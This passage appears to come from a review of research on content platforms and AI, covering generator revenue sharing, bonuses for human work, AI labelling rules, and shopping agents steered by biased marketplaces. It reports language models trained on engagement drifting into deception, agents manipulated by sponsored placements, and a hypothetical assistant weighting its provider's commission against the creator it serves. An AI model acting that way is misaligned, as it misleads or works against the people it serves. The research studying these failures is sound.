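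The automated check for disinformation is also crude. It flags any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source, so it would count a true statistic from the model's training data as disinformation and miss a false claim without numbers. El and Zou checked 20 examples of each type of problem by hand, and their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's. Twenty examples is a small sample for measuring problems that occur in only a few percent of messages.

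A platform that ranks by engagement provides the kind of feedback that El and Zou used to train language models. The platform can encourage deception without making any false statements itself, as with clickbait among human creators. Safeguards vary by subject. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Sharing work with a platform's generator

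A platform can also use creators' work to run its own content generator, which competes with them for attention. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model creators who choose the quality of their work and whether to let the generator use it. The platform steers them by dividing a fraction ρ of the generator's revenue among those who share their work, in proportion to what each contributes.

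The generator's quality is α times the total quality of the shared work, and users divide their attention in proportion to quality. Once a creator has chosen her quality x, she gains from sharing only if

ρ > x / (x + y + αz),

where y is the total quality of other creators' work and z is the part of it that they share. The more of the platform's content she makes, the higher this threshold is, because a stronger generator takes more of her audience.

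Suppose one large creator has a quality of 50, five small ones have a quality of 10 each, and α is 0.5. At ρ = 0.2, the small creators share their work. The large creator gets 40 percent of all revenue if she withholds hers, but only 36.7 percent, including her payment from the platform, if she shares it. The platform would have to raise ρ above 0.4 to get her to share.

Creators can also end up sharing when they would all be better off if nobody did. Suppose there are ten equal creators and ρ is again 0.2. Each earns more by sharing, regardless of what the others do. But when all ten share, a third of the attention goes to the generator, and the platform returns only a fifth of the revenue from that attention to the creators. If quality and total traffic stay the same, the creators' combined revenue falls by 27 percent. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

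If the platform pays creators all of the generator's revenue, the only equilibrium is for everyone to share, and if it pays nothing, nobody has a reason to. When there are many creators, paying out a small fraction ρ of the revenue can be enough, but a lower ρ also gives them less reason to make good work. In simulations, a more powerful generator needed a lower ρ to get everyone to share, but the platform's most profitable ρ was higher. The most profitable ρ probably rose because creators lose more income to such a generator, while the model assumes that only human work attracts users to the platform.

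The platform can use this method without misleading anyone, but creators have to trust its figures for the generator's revenue. They may have no way to check those figures, as with Facebook's viewing times.

### Paying for what AI leaves undersupplied

A platform may be unable to tell when creators use AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who can each make an item by hand, at a cost, or post AI output for free. Handmade items match the creator's own taste, while the AI produces some kinds of content too often and others too rarely. Instead of trying to detect AI, the platform pays a fixed bonus for any item that earns more than a set amount. The bonus favours kinds of content in short supply.

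Suppose making an item by hand costs 1, and AI output brings an average profit of 1.2, including any bonuses. A handmade item in an undersupplied niche earns 2, for a profit of 1, so the creator uses AI. If the platform offers a bonus of 0.3 for items that earn at least 1.9, her profit from handmade work rises to 1.3 and she switches. As others follow, earnings in the niche before the bonus fall to 1.9, and both options then bring a profit of 1.2.

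A larger bonus could make the market unstable. With a bonus of 0.5, handmade work would still be more profitable at earnings of 1.9, so creators would keep moving into the niche until earnings dropped below 1.9. Everyone in the niche would then lose the bonus, and creators would go back to AI. Chaimanowong shows that no equilibrium exists when the bonus is too large. At any equilibrium, some creators use AI and nobody strictly prefers to work by hand.

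In a simulation with a poorly trained AI model, the bonus raised the platform's profit from 0.781 to 0.806. Lowering the earnings threshold increased revenue but also increased bonus payments, and profit fell to 0.789. In another simulation, which ran for ten periods, each new AI model was trained on the previous period's content. Without bonuses, the content gradually converged on a type that few users wanted. Bonuses kept it closer to users' tastes and raised the platform's total profit by up to 8 percent.

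The platform doesn't always gain by paying for human work. In one example, half of users want a kind of content that the AI rarely produces. If 10 or 15 percent of AI output is of this kind, bonuses for human work increase profit. At 20 percent, the platform profits most by paying no bonuses and letting everyone use AI, although the users who want this content are still badly served.

### Requiring creators to label AI content

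Meta and YouTube have required labels on some AI-generated content since 2024. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) examines when such a rule benefits the platform. In the paper, creators can avoid AI, use it openly or use it secretly. Viewers value labelled AI content less, by an amount that varies with the subject. The platform sometimes catches creators who hide their use of AI. It can then penalise them, and viewers trust them less.

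Suppose human and AI content are equally good, but AI cuts the production cost from 0.5 to 0.25. An unlabelled item produces engagement worth 1, of which the platform keeps 30 percent. A labelled item produces engagement worth f, where f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a disclosure rule, the platform detects and labels 60 percent of AI content itself. The table compares this case with a disclosure rule whose penalty is high enough that nobody hides their use of AI.

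| | No disclosure rule | Strict disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 60% | 36% |
| Unlabelled AI items, as a share of all content | 24% | 0% |
| Average engagement per item | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average profit per creator | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The platform gains here because some creators had been using AI to save money even though it reduced engagement. The platform shares the loss of engagement but not the savings. Wu and colleagues find that creators' total profit always falls when the platform adopts a disclosure rule.

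The platform benefits from requiring AI labels only when the value of AI content and the cost savings from using it are both moderate. When AI content is very good, the platform earns more if viewers don't know that AI made it, so its interest in honest labels can disappear as AI improves.

Viewers in this model never suspect that unlabelled content is AI-made, although real viewers might start to if much of it were. The model also assumes that creators can correct false accusations without effort or expense. A detector that is right only 60 percent of the time would wrongly flag 40 percent of human-made items, and each would need correcting.

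### Platforms competing for a user's agent

An AI agent that searches for a user takes over part of the platform's power to decide who is seen. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a user's agent asks six platforms for recommendations. Each platform suggests one item and explains why it would suit the user. The agent then ranks the best three, and the user buys one of them or nothing. The researchers based the users and items on Amazon reviews, and for each request they tracked a target item that the real user had rated highly.

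When simulated users picked one platform at random and saw three items from it, the target was among the candidates about a fifth of the time. With an agent, it was among them nearly nine tenths of the time, and users bought it more than four times as often. Much of this gain comes from the simulation's design, because most targets were in only one or two of the six catalogues and users without an agent chose a platform at random, whereas real users often know which one to try first.

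When the number of platforms rose from 6 to 24, the target was among the candidates 8 percentage points more often, but users bought it 13 points less often because more items competed for the three places on the list. Expanding the list from one place to six hardly changed how often they bought it.

Hong and colleagues also varied how the platforms described their items. A third of the platforms stressed evidence and limitations, a third gave a balanced account, and a third used confident, selectively positive language without inventing any product features. The selectively positive platforms won 73 to 78 percent of first places. Their share fell to 36 to 41 percent when each agent kept a record of whether a platform's earlier claims had matched the user's experience. With these records, users also bought the target 5.8 percentage points more often.

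This suggests that an agent with memory can make exaggeration less profitable, but the test conditions were unusually favorable. Each simulated user made about 100 requests in a single product category, and the platforms never changed their approach. A language model wrote the reviews that the agent used to judge earlier claims, whereas real buyers often leave none.

### Shopping agents in biased marketplaces

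An agent that browses a platform's own pages depends more on how that platform presents its products. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine simulated marketplaces, using 52 tasks that each had one best product for the user's request. The agents bought that product 78.6 percent of the time in neutral marketplaces, but only 17.3 percent when the marketplaces steered them towards other products.

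The marketplaces used eight common methods, including sponsored placement, biased search rankings, urgency messages and prices that left out necessary costs until later. None of them falsified a fact that mattered to the decision, and agents could find all the relevant information before buying. But the marketplaces never favoured the best product, so their interests always conflicted with the user's. Because the marketplaces used all eight methods at once, Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail on real sites. They did not test human shoppers, so the results don't show that agents are easier to steer than people.

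In one experiment, an inferior product was moved to a sponsored place near the top of the results. Agents then looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best one 90 percent of the time in the neutral marketplace and never in the biased one. In all 50 failed runs, the model stopped on the first of 88 pages.

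Agents also acted on priorities the user had not stated. When a request listed two equally important qualities, agents never found the best product in the large catalogue. Among the products they inspected, they usually bought the one that was best on the quality listed first (45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other).

More capable models resisted steering better. On the general shopping tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 52 percent of the time with little reasoning and 90 percent with more. Newer models may do better. Li and colleagues also built a tool that makes an agent write down the user's request before browsing and lets it check its evidence before buying. The tool raised Sol's success rate in the large catalogue from 0 to 80 percent. Putting similar advice in the instructions raised it only to 13 percent.

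### Persuasion when the receiver is a model

A creator could likewise use an AI assistant to read a platform's advice and decide what to make. None of these experiments tested a signalling scheme on such an assistant, so what follows is inference.

The documentary example has a limit of 3/7 because the creator considers why the platform says "make it". A sponsored position gave the CAVEAT agents no evidence that a product was the best but strongly affected what they bought. An assistant that followed advice just as readily would make the film every time, even if the platform openly said "make it" regardless of demand. Obedience also assumes that the receiver's goals are fixed, but changing the order of words in a request was enough to change the agents' priorities.

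An assistant that serves many creators could compare the messages they receive. Half of the films the documentary platform recommends will make money if it follows its rule, but only 30 percent will if it recommends every film. A creator who has followed ten recommendations can't reliably tell which the platform is doing, but an assistant with results from 1,000 films would see about 500 successes in the first case and 300 in the second. Pooling results could reveal whether a platform keeps to its rule, and could also undermine schemes that depend on similar creators not comparing their recommendations. Both effects require the assistant's provider to combine data across accounts, which the agents in Hong and colleagues' main experiments did not do.

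The platform could study the assistant too. To learn how sceptical a person is, the platform has to risk sending her messages that don't work. But if an assistant runs on a publicly available model, the platform can first try thousands of messages on its own copy. El and Zou similarly point out that, in sales, training a seller on simulated buyers closely matches the real market when the real buyers are also models.

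How quickly the assistant adapts also matters. In Calvano and colleagues' model, a receiver that is still learning can correct for exaggeration if it learns faster than the sender. A language model doesn't normally learn from use between updates, although an assistant can keep records, as Hong and colleagues' agents did. A platform that tests new messages every day could therefore learn faster than the assistant. But an update could simultaneously change how thousands of assistants respond, and a scheme designed for the old version might stop working.

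An assistant's interests may also differ from those of the creator it serves. Suppose its provider earns a commission worth 0.2 for every documentary the creator makes, and the assistant gives this the same weight as her profit. The assistant then values a good film at 1.2 and a bad one at -0.8. The platform can now say "make it" in 64 percent of low-demand cases, up from 43 percent, and the assistant will still follow the advice. The scheme satisfies obedience for the assistant but no longer protects the creator, who loses 0.15 on average and would have lost nothing by ignoring the platform.
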